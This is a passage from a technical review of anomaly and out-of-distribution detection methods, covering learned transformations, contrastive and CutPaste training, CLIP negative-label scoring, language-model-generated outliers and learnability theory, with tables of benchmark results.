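where s(a, b) is the exponential of the similarity between the features of a and b, divided by a constant. The loss is low when each copy is more similar to the original than to the other copies. Fixed patterns fail because they bear no relation to the original. Leaving the input unchanged fails too, since every copy is then equally similar to everything and each fraction is 1/K. The same formula serves as the anomaly score, on the expectation that the learned transformations suit normal data and do less well on anything else.

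Qiu and colleagues compared NeuTraL AD with transformations they had designed by hand, using one-vs-rest tests on five kinds of recording. NeuTraL AD did better on four of them. On movements recorded while healthy volunteers walked, ran, sawed or imitated a seizure, it scored 92.6% and the hand-designed transformations scored 80.4%. On racket sports, it scored 86.5% against their 87.7%. They used a tenth of the test set, which includes anomalies, to choose how the masks act on the data, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

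The advantage shrank when the normal data were more varied. With nine spoken digits as normal and the tenth as the anomaly, NeuTraL AD scored 85.1%, below the 93.1% scored by local outlier factor, a method from 2000 that compares how crowded neighbouring points are. Qiu and colleagues did not expect learned transformations to help with images, where hand-designed ones already work well.

### Rotated copies as anomalies

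Tack and colleagues use rotations in a different way, as part of *contrastive learning*. In this kind of training, a program makes two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of each image. The network learns to give these two versions similar features and to give different images dissimilar ones. For a version x with partner x⁺, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(x, x′)/τ) ],

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the partner and all the versions of other images in the batch.

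Earlier researchers had found that adding rotation to the random changes sometimes made the features worse. CSI ("contrasting shifted instances") instead adds rotated copies to the batch as if they were different images. Suppose τ is 0.5, and x has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of two other images. The loss is 0.34. If a rotated copy that also has a similarity of 0.9 to x is added to the sum, the loss rises to 0.88, and the network can lower it by moving the rotated copy away from x. Tack and colleagues consider each rotated copy an anomaly relative to its original.

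CSI also trains the network to name the rotation, so it combines both uses of transformed data. To score an input, it multiplies the similarity to the nearest training image by the length of the input's feature vector, because vectors tend to be longer for normal images. It does this for all four rotations and adds the outputs for the correct rotations. In the one-vs-rest test on CIFAR-10, contrastive learning alone scored 87.9%, treating rotated copies as different images raised this to 91.6%, and naming the rotations as well raised it to 94.3%. On scenery, where naming rotations had scored 52.6%, CSI reached 78.3%. (CSI is also the competitor that a plain classifier later overtook on ImageNet with a few hundred random photographs as outliers.)

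The table shows results for other transformations. The second column gives a plain contrastive network's AUROC for distinguishing transformed copies from originals. The last two columns give the AUROC for detecting real anomalies after training the network either to ignore the transformation or to treat transformed copies as different images and predict which transformation was applied.

| Alteration | Copies against originals | Trained to ignore it | Trained to distinguish it |
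|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2% | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Shuffled pieces | 83.8% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Blank rectangle | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Noise | 74.4% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Edges only | 69.2% | 85.0% | 88.3% |

Training the detector to ignore rotation lowered its score by 11 points, while training it to distinguish rotated images from originals raised the score by 6, so the same alteration can hurt or help depending on how it is used. Tack and colleagues propose using the second column to choose an alteration, since it can be computed from normal data alone. Its values identify the best two alterations here but are little help with the rest. For example, blank rectangles are easier to tell from originals than noise or blur, but they gave slightly worse results.

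### Pasted defects

Industrial defects are a different problem, because a scratched bottle is still a bottle, with the same shape and position as a good one. Ruff and colleagues call such faults low-level sensory anomalies, as opposed to semantic anomalies such as a dog among cats. To detect such defects, Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CutPaste*, cut a small rectangle out of a normal photograph, sometimes rotated it or changed its colours, and pasted it back at a random place. They trained a two-class classifier to tell the altered photographs from the intact ones.

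The detector fits a Gaussian to the classifier's features on normal photographs. It scores a new photograph by the Mahalanobis distance of its features from the mean, not by the classifier's output. It can therefore detect a real defect that doesn't look like a pasted rectangle, as long as the defect's features are unusual.

The table compares three training tasks on the product photographs of MVTec-AD and in the one-vs-rest test on CIFAR-10.

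| Training task | Defects (MVTec-AD) | New classes (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Naming rotations | 73.1% | 91.3% |
| Spotting blank rectangles | 71.3% | 60.2% |
| Spotting pasted patches | 90.9% | 69.4% |

The ranking reverses between the two tests. Carpet looks the same from every side, and a network trained to name rotations scored 29.7% on it, much worse than guessing. It scored 35.8% on screws, which lie at various angles in the photographs, but 99.1% on toothbrushes, which all point the same way. Training on pasted patches teaches a network to look for broken edges and interrupted patterns, which an intact photograph of a frog doesn't have, even when the normal class is trucks and the frog is an anomaly.

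The average depended heavily on what filled the rectangle. It was 71.3% with plain grey, 76.1% with a random colour, 77.8% with scrambled local colours, and 90.9% with a patch from the same photograph. A grey rectangle is easy to spot without learning anything about bottles or carpets, but a piece of the same carpet has the right colours and texture and is wrong only in how it joins its surroundings. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) describes a related method, NSA, that resizes a patch and blends it seamlessly into another normal image, which removes the sharp border as a clue.

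Li, Sohn and colleagues argue that their network learns to recognise irregularity in general. In a two-dimensional map of its features, real defects hardly overlapped with the pasted patches but were separate from normal photographs. The detector also scored 98.3% on pasted digits, ellipses and hearts filled with random colours or other photographs. The map is better evidence than this score, because the hearts and ellipses are also pasted shapes with sharp borders, and detecting them is little evidence that the network can detect a defect such as a bent wire.

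The best version, which learned long thin strips as a third class, reached 95.2%. But features from a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 94.5% without any training on artificial defects, and 96.8% when taken from a better-chosen layer. Training the pretrained networks further on pasted patches raised the 94.5% to 96.6% and the 96.8% to 97.1%. Pasting therefore added very little when the network already had good features, though it helped a lot when the network was trained from scratch.

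### Which alteration suits which anomalies?

An altered copy is only useful as a counterexample if it no longer looks normal. Rotating a photograph of gravel gives another ordinary photograph of gravel, so a network can only learn to separate the two by memorising individual images. Tack and colleagues confirmed this near-copy problem with textures as the normal data and fabrics as the anomalies. CSI performed worse than plain contrastive learning when it used rotation, and better when it used noise. Golan and El-Yaniv had found the opposite for photographs of objects, where adding blur, sharpening and brightness changes to the transformations made results worse. An engineer can check for this problem with normal data alone, by measuring how easily a network tells altered copies from originals.

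The altered copies also have to differ from normal data in some of the same ways as the real anomalies, and testing on normal data can't show whether they do. Learning to spot patches pasted onto photographs of trucks did little to help a network detect frogs, even though the patched photographs are clearly not normal. The choice of alteration matters even when all the anomalies are defects. When Li, Sohn and colleagues replaced rectangular patches with thin strips, the AUROC rose from 54.4% to 83.7% on screws but fell from 93.4% to 85.8% on pills. Training on both shapes as separate classes gave 86.3% on screws and 92.4% on pills. Using several alterations is therefore a reasonable precaution when the defects aren't known in advance. However, the combination scored only 80.6% on cables, where an older one-class method with a pretrained network scored 90.9%.

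## Can a list of other class names serve as the reference?

With a network trained on captioned images, an engineer can describe the second class in words instead of collecting or altering pictures. The best-known such network, CLIP, has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images, raising the cosine similarity between the vectors of an image and its caption and lowering it for mismatched pairs. To sort cats from dogs, an engineer only has to supply the texts "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and CLIP gives each picture the name whose text is more similar to it. The engineer can add another class by adding its name, without retraining the network.

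The simplest detector built on CLIP, called MCM, uses the maximum softmax probability over the names of the normal classes, so it too has to treat an airplane as a cat or a dog. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, avoid this by adding thousands of other names. Their method, NegLabel, scores an image x by the share of its similarity that falls on the normal names:

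S(x) = Σᵢ exp(s(x, yᵢ)/τ) / [ Σᵢ exp(s(x, yᵢ)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(s(x, nⱼ)/τ) ].

Here s is the cosine similarity, y₁ to y_K are the normal class names and n₁ to n_M are the other class names. In CLIP, an image typically has a similarity of about 0.3 to a matching text and 0.1 to a mismatched one. The constant τ is therefore small, usually 0.01, so that a difference of 0.01 in similarity changes a term by a factor of 2.7.

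The table gives invented similarities for two normal names (cat and dog) and three others.

| Photograph | cat | dog | ship | teapot | invoice | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear pet | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Airplane | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Fox | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

MCM gives the pet the lowest score, although the pet is the only normal input. NegLabel adds the similarities to "cat" and "dog" together, so doubt between the two does not lower the pet's score. It flags the airplane even though "airplane" is not on the list, because "ship" is close enough. It accepts the fox because none of the three names on the list resembles a fox. If we added "wolf" to the list with a similarity of 0.27, the fox's score would fall to 0.12.

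### Choosing ten thousand names

NegLabel takes its candidates from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a lexical database of English, and keeps the 10,000 farthest from the normal names in CLIP's text space. It measures a candidate's distance as the 5th percentile of its distances to all the normal names, so that one odd normal class can't rule out a useful candidate. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the normal classes, the 5th percentile ignores roughly the 50 nearest names, so a near-synonym of a normal class could in principle stay on the list.

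With ImageNet as the normal data, NegLabel had an average FPR95 of 25.4%, compared with 34.7% for 10,000 random words. FPR95 also depended on the number of names, and was 36.1% with 1,000 names and 31.7% with 50,000.

Jiang and colleagues use a simplified detector, which counts how many names match an image, to explain why a long list helps. Suppose each name matches a normal image with a probability of 1% and an anomaly with a probability of 2%, independently of the other names. At the usual threshold, the detector would miss about 14% of anomalies with 1,000 names and almost none with 10,000. But real names overlap in meaning, and a longer list has to include names closer to the normal classes, which explains why a list of 50,000 names did worse.

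A long list also makes it more likely that a normal image matches one of the other names. NegLabel therefore splits the names into 100 groups, computes the score within each group and averages the results. If an image of a dog matches one other name as well as it matches "dog", its score falls to about 0.995 instead of 0.5. But averaging also makes an anomaly that matches only one name harder to detect, because it still scores as normal in the other 99 groups. Grouping helped overall, since FPR95 was higher without it, at 28.2%.

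### The density ratio behind the score

If CLIP's training reached its optimum, exp(s/τ) would be proportional to the density of the image among pictures that fit the text, divided by its density among all pictures. The second density is the same for every name, so it cancels out of the score and leaves

S(x) = h(x) / (h(x) + M/K).

Here h is the density of x among pictures that fit the normal names, divided by its density among pictures that fit the other names, with the names on each side weighted equally. This is the discriminator's formula again, with ρ = M/K. The reference distribution is made up of the pictures that the listed names describe. CLIP only approximates this optimum, and the average over groups is not exactly a function of h.

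Peng, Lu and colleagues also treat the list as a sample in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026). They prove that, as the number of names grows, the suitably scaled sum over other names approaches an average over the distribution the names are drawn from.

### Names from a language model

*Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gets names from GPT-3.5 rather than a dictionary, so that they suit the detector's purpose. For far anomalies, the method (EOE) has the language model sort the normal classes into broad categories and list unrelated things that look similar. For near anomalies, it requests a few lookalikes of each class. For fine distinctions, it requests other members of the same group, such as more species of bird. The engineer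 therefore has to say what kind of anomaly to expect, although EOE still beat MCM in most tests when it used only the prompt for far anomalies.

The suggested names don't have to match the actual anomalies. For one set of ten classes, the language model suggested "submarine", and images of steam locomotives were more similar to that name than to any normal class name. Asking the model for things that look different from the normal classes gave worse results.

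EOE's score is the largest softmax probability of any normal name minus a quarter of the largest probability of any other name. The first term is the product score described earlier (the probability of being normal times the largest class probability), so uncertainty between two normal classes, such as cat and dog, lowers the score. The score therefore depends on more than the density ratio.

Cao and colleagues also tried the true names of the anomalies, which a real user would not know. According to *ClusterMine* (2025), knowing them greatly simplifies the task. The table gives FPR95.

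| Normal data | Anomalies | MCM | EOE | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Scenery (Places) | 44.7% | 30.2% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 57.9% | 57.5% | 24.3% |
| Half the bird species in a dataset | The other half | 83.6% | 74.7% | 61.2% |

The difference between the last two columns shows how much detection could improve with better names. For textures, the suggested names were almost useless. For birds, CLIP accepted most of the anomalies even when the list included their true names, so no choice of names would make it a good detector of unfamiliar species.

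### Lists that grow during use

A detector can also learn what to put on the list from the inputs it receives. *OODD* (2025) keeps a dictionary of features from suspected anomalies. Adding this dictionary to NegLabel lowered FPR95 on textures from 43.6% to 30.7%. Adding it to MCM improved results on most datasets, but AUROC on Places fell from 89.8% to 87.1%.

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, create a new "name" for each image that scores below 0.3. The name is a vector, which the program finds by adjusting an invented word in the phrase "a photo of" until it minimises

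1 − cos(t, v) + λ · (average over classes of 1 + cos(t, μ_c)).

Here t is the text vector, v is the image vector, and μ_c is the average vector of 16 normal images from class c. The formula favours names that are close to the suspect image and far from the normal classes. The program then rejects any name that fits the images of some normal class at least as well as that class's own name does.

This moves the reference distribution towards the anomalies that actually arrive. However, an unusual normal image can also score below 0.3 and add a name that describes normal data. Without safeguards, the growing list had an FPR95 of 44.3%, much worse than NegLabel's fixed list. Averaging over groups lowered the FPR95 to 24.0%, shuffling the names between groups to 9.9%, and the push away from normal classes to 6.7%.

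Yang, Feng and colleagues report the following FPR95 values for ImageNet, all with the same version of CLIP. CSP enriches NegLabel's list before use, and InterNeg is an earlier method whose list grows during use.

| Method | Plants and animals | Scenes (SUN) | Scenes (Places) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.2% | 38.8% | 46.2% | 58.5% | 43.9% |
| EOE | 12.3% | 20.4% | 30.2% | 57.5% | 30.1% |
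| NegLabel | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% |
| CSP | 1.5% | 13.7% | 29.3% | 25.5% | 17.5% |
| InterNeg | 0.4% | 6.8% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 14.0% |
| TINS | 0.2% | 3.8% | 12.7% | 10.1% | 6.7% |

The comparison favours TINS because it uses normal images and the stream of test inputs, while NegLabel uses only names. Yang, Feng and colleagues also chose TINS's settings on these same four sets of anomalies. The gain required 40 adjustment steps per suspect image, which slowed the detector from 263 to 105 images a second.

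On the near anomalies in OpenOOD, TINS still had an FPR95 of 57.9%, compared with 69.5% for NegLabel. Its AUROC of 82.7% was only slightly above the 81.4% of SCALE, which adjusts the activations of a trained ImageNet classifier and uses no names. On far anomalies, TINS had an AUROC of 96.9% and SCALE had 96.5%.

### Text written to be anomalous

For text inputs, a language model can write the anomalies themselves. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) generated anomalies with Llama 3 70B and filtered out repetitive or poor results. For near anomalies, they included examples of the normal data in the prompt. For far anomalies, the model first wrote a few examples and then imitated them. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, with two normal classes and a third for the synthetic text. This is the extra-class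 design, with the text Llama 3 writes in response to the prompts as the reference distribution.

In one task the normal data were online comments, which the classifier labelled as toxic or harmless. In another they were chatbot answers, labelled as unethical or acceptable. The table gives FPR95 for the best of four scores that use no outliers, and for training on synthetic or real anomalies.

| Normal data | Anomalies | No outliers | Synthetic | Real |
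|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Maths problems | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Comments | Film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Comments | Statements about minorities | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Chatbot answers | Maths problems | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Chatbot answers | Answers about sex, drugs or weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Chatbot answers | Hateful or discriminatory answers | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

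Synthetic text worked as well as real text for maths problems, which look nothing like comments or advice, but much worse for other kinds of harmful answer. Training on synthetic answers about sex, drugs or weapons lowered accuracy on the normal task from 83.5% to 68.9%, while training on real ones lowered it to 73.5%.

Abbas and colleagues trained a separate detector for each set of anomalies. Their results therefore show that a language model can replace real examples when the engineer knows roughly what to expect, but they are weaker evidence about anomalies that nobody thought to describe in a prompt.

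### When the list misses the anomaly

NegLabel's result on plants and animals depends on WordNet's large vocabulary. When Peng, Lu and colleagues replaced WordNet with a list of common English words, FPR95 on plants and animals rose from 1.9% to 65.4%, while the results for scenes changed by less than four points. Everyday English has many words for places but few for plant species.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet itself. They examined 2,597 validation images that an earlier check had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes, and kept 655 that clearly show something else, such as a fish called a Denison barb that was labelled as an electric ray. These images were collected together with the normal ones, so a detector can't succeed by using differences in source.

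On this test, NegLabel had an average FPR95 of 74.6% with names from WordNet, 58.6% with names from a GPT model and 13.8% with the true names. CLIP and similar models can therefore recognise most of these anomalies, but only if someone supplies the right names. The best of eight ImageNet classifiers, each combined with 21 detectors, had an FPR95 of 64.4%, which is worse than NegLabel with the GPT names. The test may slightly favour the GPT names, because the annotators consulted descriptions by GPT-5.4 and kept only images that they could name.

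More than half of the 655 images show something closely related to their assigned ImageNet class, such as a different breed of dog. NegLabel selects mainly names far from the normal classes, so it tends to discard the names needed to detect such images.

### When a name is too close

Keeping those names can also cause false alarms. If "puppy" is on the list of other names, the detector may flag ordinary dogs. In one test, Cao and colleagues had to remove suggestions with a similarity above 0.85 to a normal name because the detector was flagging too many normal images. *NegAS* (2026), which applies language-model names to object detection, also ranks its candidates by similarity to the normal names and keeps the least similar ones.

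Peng, Lu and colleagues argue that no such rule is reliable, because similarity in CLIP's text space need not match similarity in meaning. They treat the dictionary as a mixture of names that fit the normal classes and names that don't, like a contaminated pool of outlier images. They assume that half of the names fit, use slightly altered copies of the normal names to estimate how much the fitting names add to an image's score, and subtract that amount. Their method lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet from 25.4% to 22.4%.

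Much of the gain could come from how the method picks dictionary names, since it takes them from crowded parts of the text space instead of choosing the names farthest from the normal classes. The subtraction probably isn't the main reason. Within one group of names, the score ranks images by their similarity to the dictionary names divided by their similarity to the normal names, and subtracting a fixed multiple of the normal similarity from the dictionary similarity hardly changes that order.

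### Classes that CLIP already knows

The anomalous classes in these tests are missing from the list of normal names, but CLIP has usually encountered them in training. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) argues that CLIP has already learned about many of the test classes from its captions, and recommends testing on specialised images such as tissue samples and satellite pictures. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025), which is not about anomaly detection, notes that overlap between test and training data makes it hard to tell generalisation from memorisation.

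A low FPR95 on photographs of plants gives little reason to expect the same on X-rays or circuit boards, where CLIP may recognize neither the normal classes nor the anomalies. The language model that proposes the names can lack the same information. Cao and colleagues suggest first prompting it to say whether it understands the normal classes, and using MCM if it answers no.

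## Does a detector trained on some anomalies recognise others?

A task classifier is trained only to separate its own classes. Li and colleagues argue that this makes it unsuitable for detecting anomalies, whichever score one computes from it. Some scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, and others measure how uncertain the predicted label is. But an anomaly can have ordinary features and a confident label, and a normal input can have unusual features or an uncertain label.

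To demonstrate the problem with features, Li and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When dogs were the anomalies, however, the Mahalanobis distance of its features had an AUROC of only 53.7%, because the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats.

A network can be uncertain about a normal image and confident about an anomalous one. Many normal ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so networks are often unsure how to label them. Scores based on uncertainty separated these photographs from real anomalies with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks also gave confident labels to close-ups of striped patterns, and the same scores detected these about as poorly as guessing would. Across 14 networks and three sets of anomalies, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95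 of 66.5%.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96.3% accurate on its own data, but a detector using its uncertainty scores accepted about 95% of sentence pairs taken from image captions, the same as random guessing. This example is less convincing because the caption pairs have the same three labels as the training data (follows, contradicts or neither). They are closer to a change in conditions than to a new class, and most researchers don't want a detector to flag such changes.

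### A detector trained on the test anomalies

A weak result might only mean that nobody has found the right score yet. To check this, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of normal images from those of the same anomalies used in the test, then tried it on new images of both kinds. They call it an oracle because no real detector has examples of the test anomalies in advance. They used four ImageNet networks and three sets of anomalies: textures, photographs of plants and animals (iNaturalist), and new classes of object (ImageNet-OOD). The oracle still made errors on the harder sets. They call the gap between its AUROC and 100% irreducible, meaning that no other score computed from the same features could remove it.

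That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the oracle can only draw flat boundaries. Suppose a single feature is centred on 0 for normal inputs, on −3 for half of the anomalies and on 3 for the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The best linear score then has an AUROC of about 50%, while distance from 0 reaches about 97%. A flat boundary is usually less restrictive with hundreds of features, so the oracle probably gives a fair estimate of the limit, but not a proof of it. The limit also applies only to a finished network, because retraining on outliers can change the features.

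The oracle did much better than the usual scores, so the features contained useful information that those scores did not use. Li and colleagues showed this by keeping only the 32 to 256 directions in which the features of normal images and anomalies together varied most. They chose the number of directions that worked best on each set of anomalies. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average.

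Which directions were useful depended on the type of anomaly. With one network, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of objects in that dataset but made detection of textures, plants and animals considerably worse. Tuning a detector on one kind of anomaly may therefore make it worse at detecting others.

### Larger networks and other remedies

Larger networks reduced these errors but did not remove them. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, up to the largest version of DINOv2, which Meta pretrained on many unlabelled images. With ImageNet-OOD as the anomalies, the oracle's AUROC was still more than 5 points below 100%, and the best of six practical scores did worse than the oracle for every network.

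Some of the benefit of pretraining comes from exposure to the test classes. In a comparison of 54 networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K detected ImageNet-OOD anomalies much better than others with similar accuracy. The usual 1,000 ImageNet classes are a subset of ImageNet-21K, and ImageNet-OOD takes its anomalies from the remaining classes, so these networks had probably trained on labelled pictures of the objects that the test treats as unknown.

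Adding a feature score to an uncertainty score helped on textures but had no clear advantage on the other two sets. Li and colleagues also tried averaging over many plausible versions of a classifier, because the versions' predictions should differ on unfamiliar inputs. With more normal training data, the versions became more alike and detection got worse. With unlimited normal data, their predictions would be identical, so differences between them could not be used to detect anomalies.

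### Cups and skyscrapers

Li and colleagues conclude that an extra class for anomalies works only when the training outliers closely resemble the anomalies in the test. To test whether training on outliers supplies the information that a task classifier lacks, they trained a network on two normal classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class that contained cups and skyscrapers. They then tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

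The experiment shows only that a detector trained on a narrow set of outliers can fail on anomalies unlike them. Cups and skyscrapers are a very poor sample of everything that is neither a keyboard nor a porcupine, and training on them never requires the network to separate porcupines from hamsters. A broader set may not fail in this way. In earlier experiments, 64 random photographs from a pool with thousands of classes were enough to beat a strong competitor.

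Li and colleagues also tested Outlier Exposure with a broader set of outliers from the OpenOOD benchmark. As described earlier, this improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on familiar ones. Accuracy fell by "over 10%" on familiar classes photographed for other collections or altered by noise, blur and fog, and it also fell on CIFAR-10 itself. Li and colleagues do not specify whether the figure means percentage points or a relative decline.

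This is a serious drawback for a system that has to work in bad weather, but it may not apply to every design. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar images, and this seems to lower its confidence on familiar objects under changed conditions too. A separate discriminator doesn't change the classifier, but it could still reject a photo of a dog in fog that the classifier had identified correctly.

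### What can a detector learn from normal data alone?

The experiments leave open whether a better algorithm could solve the problem. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when an algorithm that trains only on normal data is guaranteed to approach the lowest achievable error as those data increase. They call detection learnable if this happens at a rate that holds for every combination of normal data and anomalies under consideration. They extended their results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

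If every combination is possible, detection is not learnable. The difficulty comes from inputs that could be either normal or anomalous. Suppose that 20% of normal inputs and 60% of anomalies fall in the same region, where nothing distinguishes them. The table shows the errors a detector makes in that region, as a share of all inputs.

| Share of anomalies among future inputs | Errors if it accepts the region | Errors if it rejects the region |
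|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 18% |
| 50% | 30% | 10% |

The better choice depends on how common anomalies will be. The normal training data are the same whether anomalies are common or rare, so collecting more normal data can't show which choice is better.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Steinwart and colleagues, which guarantees that, with enough data, a classifier finds the density level set. In their theory, the user supplies the missing information by choosing a reference distribution and a threshold, and the guarantee covers the level set those choices define. Real anomalies from another distribution may still fall inside that set.

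Detection can fail even when normal data and anomalies never overlap. Fang and colleagues (2022) proved this for sets of rules with limited complexity. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves it without that restriction. It also disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper, using rules that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. An algorithm can't tell from a finite sample of normal numbers which number is the exception. If half of all future inputs are anomalies, every algorithm has an expected error of at least 25% in some case without overlap.

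Fang and colleagues show that guarantees are possible with a bounded input space and a finite list of possible normal distributions. In this setting, detection is learnable exactly when, for each normal distribution, a single available rule can come arbitrarily close to minimising both false alarms and misses, whichever of the possible anomalies turn up. In other words, the normal data alone must be enough to determine a good rule. For the cat and dog network, rejecting everything except cats and dogs works against both airplanes and X-rays. No such rule exists if blurred dogs occur among the normal data and might also count as anomalies.

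Garov and Chaudhuri consider the case where every anomaly is farther than some known distance τ from all normal data. A detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an anomaly, and its false alarms disappear as the training examples fill the region of normal data. If the size of that region has a known limit, the engineer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Without such a limit, the method still works with enough examples, but no fixed number is enough in every case.

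The same approach can work for near anomalies if they don't overlap with the normal data and their density changes smoothly, within known limits. Their density is zero wherever there are normal data, so it is low nearby, and a small enough ball around each training example contains few anomalies. If instead the density of the normal data is smooth, the detector can estimate it and accept the regions where it is high enough.

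These guarantees can require an enormous amount of data. Covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes at least 3.9 billion balls of radius 0.1, and a small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, but they leave identifying those properties to future work.

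Both theories also leave out auxiliary outliers. Such outliers can help by narrowing down the possible anomalies, but only if future anomalies resemble them.

### When learning from outliers carries over

There appears to be no published reply to Li and colleagues, so the opposing evidence comes from other experiments. Training on broad collections of outliers has repeatedly improved detection on datasets not used in training. In the 2022 comparison of designs, combining the discriminator with the classifier also limited the damage from badly chosen outliers. These results contradict the idea that training on outliers teaches a network only about those outliers. However, the test anomalies often included classes or kinds of photograph similar to those in the training pool.

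Ilyas and colleagues tested the effect of such similarity directly. Their training street scenes contained 90 kinds of painted object, all in one extra class, and 20 of these kinds also occurred in the test sets. They retrained once without those 20 kinds and once without 20 kinds that did not occur in the test sets. The table gives the average precision for two object detectors on two sets of real photographs.

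| Objects used in training | DINO-DETR, RoadAnomaly | DINO-DETR, LostAndFound | Grounding DINO, RoadAnomaly | Grounding DINO, LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 kinds | 26.0% | 32.0% | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Without 20 kinds found in the tests | 25.8% | 30.5% | 28.4% | 25.6% |
| Without 20 other kinds | 25.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 25.1% |

Removing the objects found in the tests cost DINO-DETR at most 1.5 points. Without any painted objects, it had scored only 2.4% on RoadAnomaly and 5.2% on LostAndFound, so nearly all of the improvement carried over to other kinds of object. Grounding DINO lost more, but it lost even more when the 20 unrelated kinds were missing. For that detector, having a varied set of outliers seems to matter more than having the right ones. (Grounding DINO had also learned to find objects by name before this training, so some of the objects may already have been familiar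 to it.)

This is the best evidence here against the pessimistic reading of the cups and skyscrapers, since it also concerns an extra class. But street scenes make the task easier, because the unfamiliar objects are mostly on or near a road, and a detector can learn to flag anything there that isn't a vehicle or a pedestrian. A detector can't rely on that context when a photograph comes from an unknown source.

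The extra class also reduced performance less than Li and colleagues found Outlier Exposure did. DINO-DETR's average precision on familiar objects fell from 40.8% to 38.8%, with the largest drop, 3.5 points, on bicycles. However, the test images were ordinary driving scenes, not images chosen to have noise or fog.

### Normal objects hidden among the anomalies

Some of the apparent failures of detectors are mistakes in the tests. If an image labelled as an anomaly contains a normal object, a detector that accepts it gets an error for a reasonable decision. Suppose a detector accepts 20% of real anomalies and 95% of normal images. If one in ten of the supposed anomalies is actually normal, its measured FPR95 is

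0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 95% = 27.5%.

*In or Out?* (2023) introduced NINCO, a cleaner ImageNet test set, and cleaned samples of older test sets. NINCO contains 5,879 images from 64 classes, each checked by hand for normal objects, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). *In or Out?* found that many detectors work better than earlier results suggested, but that most detection scores are unreliable with some classifiers. Many combinations of score and classifier failed even simple checks. The ImageNet-OOD set used in the oracle experiment, from *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), is also hand-checked and is larger, with about 31,800 images from 637 classes.

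A recent comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues suggests how much cleaning can matter. They used EVA02-L, a large and accurate ImageNet classifier, and picked the best of 21 scores for each test set. On eleven popular sets in their original form, the FPR95 averaged 22.6% and ranged from 1.2% to 48.2%. On pooled, cleaned samples from the same eleven sets, it was 12.2%. Contamination may not explain the whole difference, because the pooled figure weights some sets more than others.

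Checking images by hand is difficult even for specialists. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined 474 ImageNet validation images that an earlier team had marked as showing none of the 1,000 classes, and found an object from one of those classes in 197 of them.

Cleaning therefore addresses part of the criticism, since some reported misses were not real misses. It doesn't address the oracle result, because Li and colleagues already used ImageNet-OOD, one of the cleaned sets. Changed conditions remain a separate problem, which Zhang and colleagues found difficult for every current approach.

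### Near anomalies in 2025 and 2026

For ImageNet, OpenOOD uses two sets of near anomalies, NINCO and SSB-hard. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes SSB-hard as 49,000 images from 980 classes that belong to ImageNet-21K but not to the usual 1,000. Fi-ImageNet-1k, the set that Rozumnyi and colleagues built from labelling mistakes in ImageNet, is harder than both. In the table of recent FPR95 values, the Swin-T figures come from *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which proposes the score in the second row, and the DINOv2 figure comes from Li and colleagues.

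| Network and score | SSB-hard | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T, softmax | 80.9% | 61.2% | – | – |
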